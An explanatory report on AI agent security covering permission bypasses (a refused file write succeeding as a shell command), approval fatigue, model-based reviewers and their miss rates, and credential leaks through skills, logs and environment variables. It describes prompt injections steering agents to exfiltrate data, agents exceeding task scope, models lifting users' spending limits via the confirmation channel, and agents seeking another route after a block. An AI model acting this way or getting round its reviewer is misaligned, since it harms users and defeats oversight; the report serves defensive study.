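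They then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, each at a fixed version. The experiments tested 25 of the mechanisms, chosen because documentation could not show whether code enforced a boundary or whether it was only an instruction in the prompt. Some runs used scripted tool calls, and others used a real model, the same one throughout. Scripted calls are helpful because a model's refusal to write to a forbidden file does not show that the framework would have blocked the write.

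The earlier analysis, which was based on documents, was fairly reliable. The results matched it for 16 of the 25 mechanisms and led to a more precise description of another seven. The remaining two moved from "missing" to "present but weakly protected", so their earlier ratings were slightly too harsh.

The most relevant result for permissions is that a refused file write succeeded when it was run as a command. Network checks had the same weakness, since a restriction on one tool did not apply to the others. Blocking a website in the page-fetching tool therefore does not necessarily stop the agent from contacting it through another tool.

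A check around the whole process, such as a sandbox, would avoid this. The operating system can prevent the agent and every program it starts from writing outside a given folder, whichever tool makes the attempt. All three coding agents offer a sandbox, but Li and colleagues point out that it encloses the agent as a single unit. A tool call that follows from a stranger's web page therefore has the same permissions as one that follows from the user's request.

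Li and colleagues found that sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task, inherit that agent's permissions. A sub-agent that only needs to read a page and report back may therefore also be able to edit files. Stopping a task was also unreliable. The identifier that an agent holds for a background task can refer to a wrapper around the program, so the agent may report that the task has stopped while the program keeps running.

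The experiments cover three products at particular versions and do not include OpenClaw. They test whether a boundary holds and do not estimate how often an attacker would get through. Using a single model is a smaller limitation for the file result, because a check that exists only in the file tool will miss a command whichever model produced it.

### Why a general command tool is hard to restrict

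A narrow tool has a specific function that the framework can check. For example, a user can allow a tool that creates calendar events from a title and a time, but refuse one that deletes events. A command tool has one main field, which can contain a request to run almost any program on the computer, so allowing the tool means allowing the agent to do almost anything.

Auditing is also harder when many tools are variants of the command tool, as McCauley and colleagues noted of OpenClaw. A reader learns very little from a log of fifty uses of exec without working out what each command did.

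An allowlist of programs helps only partly, because you often can't tell from a program's name what it will do. The same file manager can list a folder or delete it. Interpreters, which run code in languages such as Python, are even harder to handle, because allowlisting one permits any code it is given, including code the model just wrote.

OpenClaw's developers have added rules to narrow the gap:

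- If a command joins several commands together, each of them has to satisfy the allowlist.
- A user can restrict an entry to particular arguments, for example allowing an interpreter to run one named script.
- An optional strict setting requires approval when a command contains code for an interpreter to run directly, even if the interpreter is on the allowlist. This setting is off by default.

An ordinary user could easily miss how these rules interact. If the allowlist has both a restricted and an unrestricted entry for a program, the unrestricted entry still lets everything through. Another option treats programs mentioned by a skill (an installable package of instructions for the agent) as if they were on the allowlist for nodes. OpenClaw describes this as a convenience for trusted environments and advises users who want strict control to leave it off. With the option on, installing a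 skill can widen the agent's permissions without the user opening the allowlist.

No checker can predict the effects of every possible program from a command's text, so better rules will not fully solve the problem. The framework can instead ask a person to approve the command, limit its effects with a sandbox, or replace the command tool with narrow tools for known jobs, as McCauley and colleagues recommend.

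But narrow tools make more work for developers, who have to write and maintain one for each job. A command tool lets the agent use the software already on the computer, so a user who wants to convert an unusual audio file doesn't have to wait for an audio-conversion tool. Much of a general assistant's appeal comes from this flexibility, as does much of the difficulty of restricting it.

### Why developers choose permissive defaults

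OpenClaw's documentation explains the default by describing the product as "a personal assistant for one trusted operator". An organisation that needs more protection has to configure it. That reasoning covers strangers giving orders to the agent, but not prompt injection or mistakes by the model, which can lead the agent to run commands the operator never wanted.

Convenience is probably the larger reason. People use OpenClaw from a phone, and for jobs that run while they are asleep or at work. A coding agent can ask someone who is already at the terminal, but a personal assistant may have to send its question to a chat app and wait. Many early users did not want to be asked at all. Snyk saw numerous people on the social network X who had set up their agents to fetch and answer email with no human involved.

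Approval prompts were also malfunctioning around the time of the April change. OpenClaw's release notes for that version list six fixes to exec approvals. One stopped an "Allow Always" button from disappearing in Telegram, and another made approvals available in chat apps where a separate setting had hidden them. A prompt that appears in the wrong place, or never appears, makes an assistant seem broken. That may have led the developers to remove the prompts, but this is a guess, because they gave no reason in the notes.

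Every user also notices unnecessary approval questions on the first day, while a useful one may come only once in several months, or never. A developer who hears mostly from annoyed users has an incentive to remove the questions, even if a rare disaster would do more harm than all the interruptions.

Li and colleagues offer a historical explanation that fits this. Operating systems acquired each of their protections in response to a particular threat, such as one program interfering with another or a user using up a shared machine's resources. Developers gave agents the corresponding functions on the assumption that the model would cooperate, and the protections they added later were incomplete and mostly advisory. If protections come only in response to real threats, permissive defaults may become stricter after enough losses. OpenClaw's record in 2026 gives some reason to doubt this, since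 its developers had already received detailed warnings when they turned the approval prompts off.

None of these reasons explains why the sandbox is also off. A user who dislikes approval prompts could still have an agent that runs commands freely inside a sandbox and asks only when it needs to act outside it. The sandbox would break some tasks, because an assistant that manages a whole computer needs access to much of it, and it would not prevent misuse of an email account that the agent is allowed to use. But this arrangement would keep most of the convenience for jobs that need only a few files, and it is close to what OpenClaw's developers first planned.

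## Does asking for approval make an agent safe?

If OpenClaw's users turned the approval prompts back on, a person would have to allow each unlisted command before it ran. This helps only if the person refuses the harmful commands. In three studies from 2026, people approved from 24% to 86% of the actions they should have refused.

### What a reviewer needs

To review an action properly, a person has to see what will actually run, understand what it would do and have time to think about it. The agent must also be unable to answer the approval prompt itself.

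Many approval prompts are uninformative because they show a command rather than its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts 31 in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Sometimes a user can't tell whether an action is safe to approve, even with its full details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name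 all look fine, and the user can spot the problem only by knowing what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
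| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated above the buttons | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long to answer as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours.

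How well users understand an approval prompt also depends on their technical background. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company launched Claude Code with approval prompts because its typical user was a developer who could read commands. For Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, Anthropic decided not to expect users to judge commands and confined the agent to a virtual machine instead.

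Plain language doesn't fully solve this. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The prompts described each action in ordinary words. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action still approved those seven 40% of the time. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, though. Almost 90% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might welcome even if they hadn't asked for it.

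The last requirement is that the user answers through a channel the agent can't reach, which is why OpenClaw hides its approval panels from the agent on macOS. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale lifted their users' spending limits when they could reach the channel meant for the user's confirmation.

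### Approval fatigue

People tend to read approval prompts less carefully as they receive more of them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A reviewer can read five requests a day carefully, but one who gets five hundred will probably be clicking "approve" out of habit by the three-hundredth.

Anthropic has published the most data on this. Its earlier articles say that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates are weak evidence of fatigue on their own, though they are often cited as such. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 99% of them. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some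 of what they are shown. But the two rates are hard to compare, since people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

In a controlled experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

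This drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main explanation for the result, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved the dangerous command about five times out of six. The testers may have cared less than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. They also had no reason to expect an attack, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, half of which were harmful. Real users are probably closer to Anthropic's testers in what they expect, but they have more to lose.

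Suppose an agent sends its user 200 prompts a day, 1% of them are for harmful actions, and the user misses 85% of the harmful ones. (These numbers are invented, although the last is close to the result of Anthropic's experiment.) Then:

200 prompts × 0.01 harmful × 0.85 missed = 1.7 harmful actions approved per day

In ten working days, the user answers 2,000 prompts and stops only about three harmful actions. The user approves almost 100% of prompts and a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes them.

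### How people change their habits

Many users turn the approval prompts off. In a February 2026 study summarised by CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. By the summer, a quarter of all interactive sessions started in the mode that skips the prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written rules allowing some commands in advance, and many of these rules covered whole interpreters.

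Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Anthropic suggests that these users have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. This may work well for a task that slowly drifts off course, but it is little help against a command that deletes a folder in a second. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links automatic approval to 80 of its 290 reports. The reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so that number does not show how risky automatic approval is.

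Careful code review doesn't seem to carry over to approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. A developer can therefore read every line of a finished program and still approve, without close review, a command that copies a customer database, since that command leaves no trace in the code.

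Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Knowing about incidents probably does not make people careless, and developers who delegate more may hear about more incidents. Still, the result casts doubt on any plan that relies on warning users to pay attention.

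### When the reviewer is a model

Several frameworks now use a model to review the agent's actions because, unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't get bored. Anthropic made its version, "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the built-in default for terminal sessions on every plan, so users who want the more cautious prompts of manual mode now have to select it.

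Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. The user can inspect and undo the edits later. Commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere go to the reviewer unless a narrow rule already allows them.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it, and it does not read the results of earlier tool calls, so instructions planted in a web page can't reach it directly. But without those results, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

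Each review has up to two steps. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it blocks, the model considers the same action again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
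| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step makes the reviewer much less annoying but somewhat less safe. The 17% figure comes from only nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

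When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is available to ask. OpenClaw's reviewer can pass a single doubtful command to the user. That seems better for rare but serious actions, because one blocked request isn't enough to reach Claude Code's limit. But it also brings back some of the prompts that the reviewer was meant to remove.

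Letting the agent try again is also risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, such as reading a sensitive file to find a setting. But if the user objected to the goal, the agent may still achieve it in a way that the reviewer accepts.

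### How well model reviewers perform

In Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more, and 110 would still have got past both.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

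A third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is only limited evidence for the reviewer, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded just 0.09% of the time on average without one. A reviewer's effect is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded in full-access mode and 5.83% with automatic review. So a reviewer can probably stop many of the injections that fool the agent, but some fool both.

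Anthropic makes the product that these tests favour. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, Codex and another coding agent, Qwen Code, on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded the decisions of each product's reviewer. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. In this sample, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the reviewers could distinguish permitted actions from out-of-scope ones.

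The type of harm explains much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's. Anthropic's testers and reviewer saw commands that were obviously dangerous. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets, and it tries to delete some that belong to a colleague. Nothing in the request limited the deletion to the user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. The reviewer had no way to know the rule, so it is a little harsh to call these errors of judgment.

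Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files or jobs the agent could change, and where. Miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the full tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Switching to stronger reviewer models did not reliably help. With one stronger model, Claude Code's misses seemed to fall only because the model refused to answer in the second step, and Claude Code treats a refusal there as a block.

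The researchers wrote these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they knew exactly which limits mattered. An ordinary user who forgets to mention a colleague's files in the request may well forget them in a permission rule too, but might recognise the colleague's name in an approval prompt. People know limits they never wrote down, which is a good reason to keep asking them about some actions.

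### What happens when the reviewer fails

A reviewer that depends on a model can also crash, lose its connection or return nonsense. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues simulated five such failures in Claude Code's reviewer and five in Codex's. All ten ended in a block after one to three minutes of retries, so both reviewers failed safely.

Li and colleagues also sent harmless actions to both reviewers, using the same model for each. Codex's reviewer approved all 30, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15, refusing one because it mistook a worthless test file for something the user could not recover. The study did not test harmful actions, so it does not measure how often either reviewer would wrongly approve one, and a reviewer that approved everything would have scored perfectly on this part.

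These results don't rule out that the agent could influence its reviewer. Both reviewers read the command under review, which the agent wrote. Codex's reviewer also reads tool results and the agent's own justification, and Codex stores the decision in a file that the agent can write to. Claude Code's reviewer gives the agent fewer ways to influence it. Nobody has shown that either reviewer is tamper-proof, so neither yet counts as a reference monitor.

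### Which actions are worth a question?

A framework could ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or outward-facing, meaning that it sends something to other people, spends money or changes a system that others use. For example, it would ask before deleting the only copy of a photo but not before renaming it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* covers the same February study, in which most agent actions were low-risk and reversible, so this rule could remove most of the prompts.

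Asking about fewer actions would make the user safer only if they caught a larger share of the harmful requests they still saw. In the invented example, the user stopped 0.3 harmful actions a day. Suppose a narrower gate asks about only 20 of the 200 actions, and these include 80% of the harmful ones, or 1.6 a day. The other 0.4 run without approval. To do as well as before, the user has to catch about 19% of the harmful requests (0.3 ÷ 1.6) instead of 15%. A user who catches half of them stops 0.8 a day, more than twice as many as before.

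But a careful reader would stop more harmful requests with the broad gate. Someone who caught 90% of them would stop 1.8 a day, which is more than the narrow gate would show them in total. Asking about everything is therefore reasonable for a short, sensitive task with an expert watching. For a personal assistant that runs all day, it probably wastes the user's attention.

Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them read more carefully. Even the fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17%, slightly below the 19% needed here. In another part of Yan's study, a model handled the actions it classified as safe, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, no better than the 40% among people who saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the result suggests that prompts need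 to be more informative as well as fewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could undo the action, and Hossain and colleagues' results support showing what the action would do.

It can also be hard to decide which actions belong in the narrow group. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, and an email to oneself is less serious than one to a customer. Yan built a classifier that used tools' descriptions to sort them by their consequences. In a simulation of users who had forbidden a category of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. An agent should also ask for approval before some reversible actions. A small edit to its own instruction files is easy to undo, but it can affect every later session before anyone notices.

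Users can write the rules themselves, but Yan found that they often put off the decision. Participants who could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, more than either of the other groups. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain. Still, an "ask" rule may make people feel that they have already dealt with the risk.

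A sandbox makes the narrow approach safer because it limits the damage from actions that nobody reviews. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The same reduction in the invented example would leave 32 of the 200 daily prompts, mostly for actions that reach outside the sandbox.

Developers seem to want their agents to stop at similar points. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted a check-in before an agent changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic likewise advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on. A model reviewer can handle routine commands, as long as the user can undo its mistakes.

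## Where do agents keep passwords and keys, and what would protect them?

When a harmful action gets past a reviewer, the damage depends partly on which secrets the agent can reach. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, one plaintext file held the keys to the user's model and chat accounts. Emptying that file would have helped, but secrets tend to end up in other places while an agent works.

### Where secrets end up

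Suppose a user gives an agent a GitHub token so that it can update a website's code. The token probably starts in a configuration file belonging to the framework or the project. Many projects keep keys and other settings in a file called .env. Developers usually tell their version-control software to leave this file out of shared code, but that doesn't hide it from an agent working in the same folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists several complaints about this from Codex users. In one case, Codex read the .env file without permission while exploring a project to fix a failing test. Other users complained that they couldn't hide such files from it.

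The token may then become an environment variable, which is a named value that a program receives when it starts. Programs normally pass these values to any programs they start. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, every command that Claude Code runs inherits the secrets in its environment, even inside a sandbox. Its local tool servers and its hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in a session, inherit them too. A program that only resizes the website's photos therefore receives the GitHub token.

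If one of these programs prints the token, the output goes to the model and into the session transcript, the saved record of the conversation. Claude Code keeps its transcript in plaintext. In its threat model of OpenClaw, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warns that OpenClaw's session logs contain whole conversations and stay on disk indefinitely unless the user sets up log rotation. OpenClaw can redact sensitive patterns from these logs, but the filter can only remove secrets it recognises.

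The agent might also save the token in its memory notes to avoid asking for it again. Deleting the note later would not delete every copy. In tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that the transcript kept the text of a deleted note. Notes saved at the user level also loaded in every project, so a token for one client's website could appear in a session about another client's website.

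Third-party skill developers sometimes leave their own keys in the code, and a skill that runs with the agent's permissions can also read the user's keys.

Even an upgrade can leave extra copies of a token. OpenClaw 2.0 moved sessions and transcripts into a database, and Pogorelec mentions archived copies of the old transcript files, which users need to downgrade. Someone trying to erase a leaked token would probably have to check both the database and the archive. Revoking the token is usually safer, because any remaining copies are then harmless.

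### Why an agent makes an old risk worse

Developers kept keys in plaintext files long before agents existed, and malware running under their account could always read them. Unlike a text editor, an agent may open files without being asked, follow instructions it finds in them and post the results online, all during an ordinary task. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Li and colleagues point out that an agent has all three by default if it acts with the user's full authority and nothing controls its network traffic.

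*Secure agent setup*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, describes three ways that a session can leak credentials. In the first, which needs no attacker, a user asks for help setting up a GitHub login, and the agent opens a password file to save the user a step. In the second, someone sends the project a security report that asks for the contents of a credentials file "for context", and the agent complies. In the third, the agent never reads the key itself, but it starts a command that reads the key from inherited environment variables.

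However, agents don't necessarily use every key they can access. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents using software that accidentally left keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment. No agent used another vendor's key, and none of the keys appeared in the requests that the test recorded. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary work, but the agents had no need for the keys. The result is little evidence of what they would do if a web page contained instructions to reveal one.

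Li and colleagues first confirmed that under Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. They then asked a real model in each framework to read a secret this way. The Codex CLI agent printed the secret in all five runs, and the Claude Code agent printed it in four of five. The Gemini CLI agent always masked the value first.

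None of the frameworks blocked the read, so Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's behaviour. It is encouraging that the secret was masked in five runs, but that doesn't guarantee the model will mask it next time. The test used a direct request rather than a prompt injection, and a user who asks for a secret may well be entitled to see it. Even so, printing the secret sends it to the model provider and leaves a copy in the transcript.

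### Leaks through third-party skills

The largest body of evidence on leaks comes from skills, which often contain scripts as well as instructions. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for signs of careless credential handling and picked 3,156 to run.

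The researchers ran these skills in Claude Code, inside isolated containers containing fake keys. Each key carried a unique marker so they could trace it if it leaked. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with instructions planted in the content it processed. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

About 3% of the sampled skills, 520 in total, had confirmed leaks. Of these, 437 were judged careless and 83 malicious. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because each run lasted at most two minutes and the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript.

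Leftover debugging output was the most common mistake, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%) in the careless skills. A developer adds a line that prints a login token to check that the login works, then forgets to remove the line before publishing the skill. In an ordinary program, the token appears in the terminal of whoever runs it. An agent framework also adds the output to the model's input, where a later question or an injected instruction can retrieve the token.

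Developers had also written credentials directly into the files of 107 skills, some of which also leaked debugging output. In 72% of these cases, the project's history showed signs of AI-assisted programming, and Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants are spreading the habit. They may be right, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all skills is written with AI help.

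After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with embedded credentials. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a project that don't automatically receive its later changes. Anyone who finds one of these forks can still use the credentials in it unless the owner has revoked them.

These leaks are also difficult to detect automatically. For 76% of the affected skills, the researchers had to read the instructions and the code together to find the leak. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts, but its code sent the user's credentials to an outside address. Many legitimate skills also read a key and send it to a server to log in. Only the description shows that a weather skill has no reason to send the user's other credentials.

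Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal execution, but by their own classification only 283 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run and at least once when the content contained planted instructions. So for nearly half of the affected skills, the leak depended mainly on an attack.

### Thefts of agents' credentials

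Criminals have already stolen secrets from an OpenClaw user, apparently without targeting OpenClaw. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers (malware that collects passwords and other valuable files), found an OpenClaw configuration among the data taken from an infected computer. The malware used a general routine that collects files with certain extensions and folders with certain names, and had no component designed for OpenClaw.

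The Hacker News (2026) reported the finding in February. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told the site that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since 2018, which suggests that malware older than an agent can steal its secrets.

The stolen files included the token for the user's gateway and a private key that identified the user's device to OpenClaw. With the token, the thief could control the agent remotely if the gateway was reachable from outside, which it isn't by default. The malware also took the agent's persona and memory files. Replacing the token doesn't undo the exposure of months of notes about private messages and appointments. Hudson Rock documented the theft on one machine and did not report that anyone had used the stolen data.

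Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, analyses five other incidents or groups of incidents involving the credentials of developers and coding agents:

| Incident | What happened | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tool server, 2025 | A malicious post in a public project led an agent to copy private code into a public proposal | One token covered every project the user could reach |
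| "Comment and Control", 2026 | Text in the title of a proposed code change made several agents leak a project's secrets | The secrets were in the agents' environment |
| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | Branch names and settings files in projects led to stolen tokens and bypassed checks | The checks ran inside the agent, where project content could turn them off |
| Nx packages, 2025 | Malicious software packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Any local program could read the keys on disk |
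| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025–2026 | A worm stole publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into its victims' packages | Long-lived tokens worked from any machine |

The malicious Nx packages also used AI coding agents already installed on victims' machines to search for secrets. An installed agent could therefore help malware that arrived some other way.

The GitHub case is different because nobody stole the token. The agent used it as designed, but on behalf of a stranger, like the compiler in Hardy's story, so better storage would not have helped. In "Comment and Control", the secrets left through the code-hosting service that the agents were already using, so blocking unfamiliar websites would not have stopped the leak.

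Ganesan chose these incidents to illustrate different failures, so they don't show how often each one happens. Ganesan also cites surveys that give some idea of how common the underlying weakness is. Astrix Security analyzed 5,205 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on long-lived keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited tokens. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 (about 9%) still worked.

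### Which storage methods stop which threats?

A method that protects a key from a laptop thief may not protect it from a misled agent. The table below compares five methods, assuming the agent runs without a sandbox under the user's own account.

| Where the secret is | Stolen disk | Malware running as the user | Misled agent | Leaked log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext file | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if a program printed it |
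| File that only the user's account can read | Exposed, because the thief can read the disk on another computer | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if a program printed it |
| File encrypted at rest | Protected if the decryption key is not on the disk too | Exposed if the malware can get it decrypted | Exposed if the agent can get it decrypted | Exposed if a program printed the decrypted value |
| Environment variable | Exposed if it was loaded from a file on the disk | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if a program printed it |
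| Credential broker | Depends on how the broker stores it | Hidden if the broker is properly isolated, but the malware may be able to use it | Hidden if the broker is properly isolated, but the agent can use it | Usually safe, because the log contains a placeholder |

Restricted file permissions keep out other people who use the same computer, but not the agent, because the operating system treats anything the agent does as the user's own action. Running the agent under a separate account would let the permissions block it too, but the user would then have to give that account access to each file the agent needs.

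Frameworks can add their own restrictions. In Claude Code, a user can forbid the agent to read a particular file. The rule covers the built-in file tools and common commands that name the file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, without the sandbox the rule doesn't block a search through a whole folder or a script that opens the file. With the sandbox's file isolation on, the operating system blocks those reads too. Other settings can replace a secret with a placeholder when a sandboxed command reads it, or remove secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts.

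Encryption at rest often doesn't protect a secret from an agent that can run commands under the same account as its framework. Suppose an agent checks its user's email every night while the user is asleep, and keeps the mailbox token in an encrypted file. The framework has to decrypt the token without anyone typing a password, so it needs access to the decryption key, which might be in another file or in the operating system's password store. The agent can often read that key too, or request the decrypted token in the same way the framework does, and an injected instruction could make it do so.

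Browsers encrypt saved passwords, but Hudson Rock notes that infostealers already have dedicated modules for decrypting and reading Chrome's data. It expects malware developers to build similar modules for agents.

Auth0, a company that sells login systems, argues that a malicious OpenClaw skill has the same access as every other skill, even if the user encrypts the credentials file and regularly replaces the keys. It recommends delegation, in which each skill receives only the access the user has granted it. Auth0 has a commercial interest in that recommendation, but its objection to relying on encryption is sound.

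### How OpenClaw moved from plaintext to references

OpenClaw's developers had added an alternative to plaintext keys by late February 2026. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* (2026) describes secret references, configuration entries that specify where to find a secret instead of containing it. They were optional then, and the current version of the document still calls them "additive", so users can still put plaintext keys directly in the configuration.

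A reference to a model provider's key now works roughly like this:

1. The user stores the key in a password manager, for example, and puts a reference to it in OpenClaw's configuration.
2. When the gateway starts, it fetches the key and keeps it in memory.
3. OpenClaw creates an encrypted placeholder and passes it through most of its own code in place of the key. Logs and error messages then contain the placeholder.
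4. Just before a request leaves for the model provider, OpenClaw replaces the placeholder with the key. If it does not recognise a placeholder, it refuses to send the request.

Some providers' software can't work with placeholders, so OpenClaw has to supply the real key slightly earlier. If the gateway can't fetch a key, it usually starts without the affected service and does not try a different credential.

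A reference is only as safe as the place it refers to, which can be an environment variable, a file, an outside program such as a password manager, or OpenClaw's own store. If a user moves a key from the configuration into another plaintext file and references that file, the agent may still be able to open the file.

OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* says that references are "not a process-isolation boundary" and that an agent can still read any plaintext key left in a file it can reach. To finish moving to references, users have to delete old copies of their keys from the configuration, the database of login profiles, .env files and generated model files, then run an audit to check for leftovers. They also have to isolate any credentials that references do not support. Users who add references but skip the cleanup may leave their keys as exposed as before.

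### The shared store in version 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0 added a shared secret store with two kinds of entry, protected and agent-readable. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, nobody can display a protected secret through the normal interface after saving it. OpenClaw puts the plaintext value of an agent-readable entry into the environment of commands that run on the gateway's machine, where the agent can print it, save it or send it elsewhere. An agent-readable entry can be useful for a harmless setting such as a region name, but it is the wrong choice for a bank's API key.

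The agent can also ask the user for a secret it needs. The user types it into a masked prompt, and the gateway saves it directly in the store. The user therefore doesn't have to paste the key into the chat, which is one of the easiest ways to leak it.

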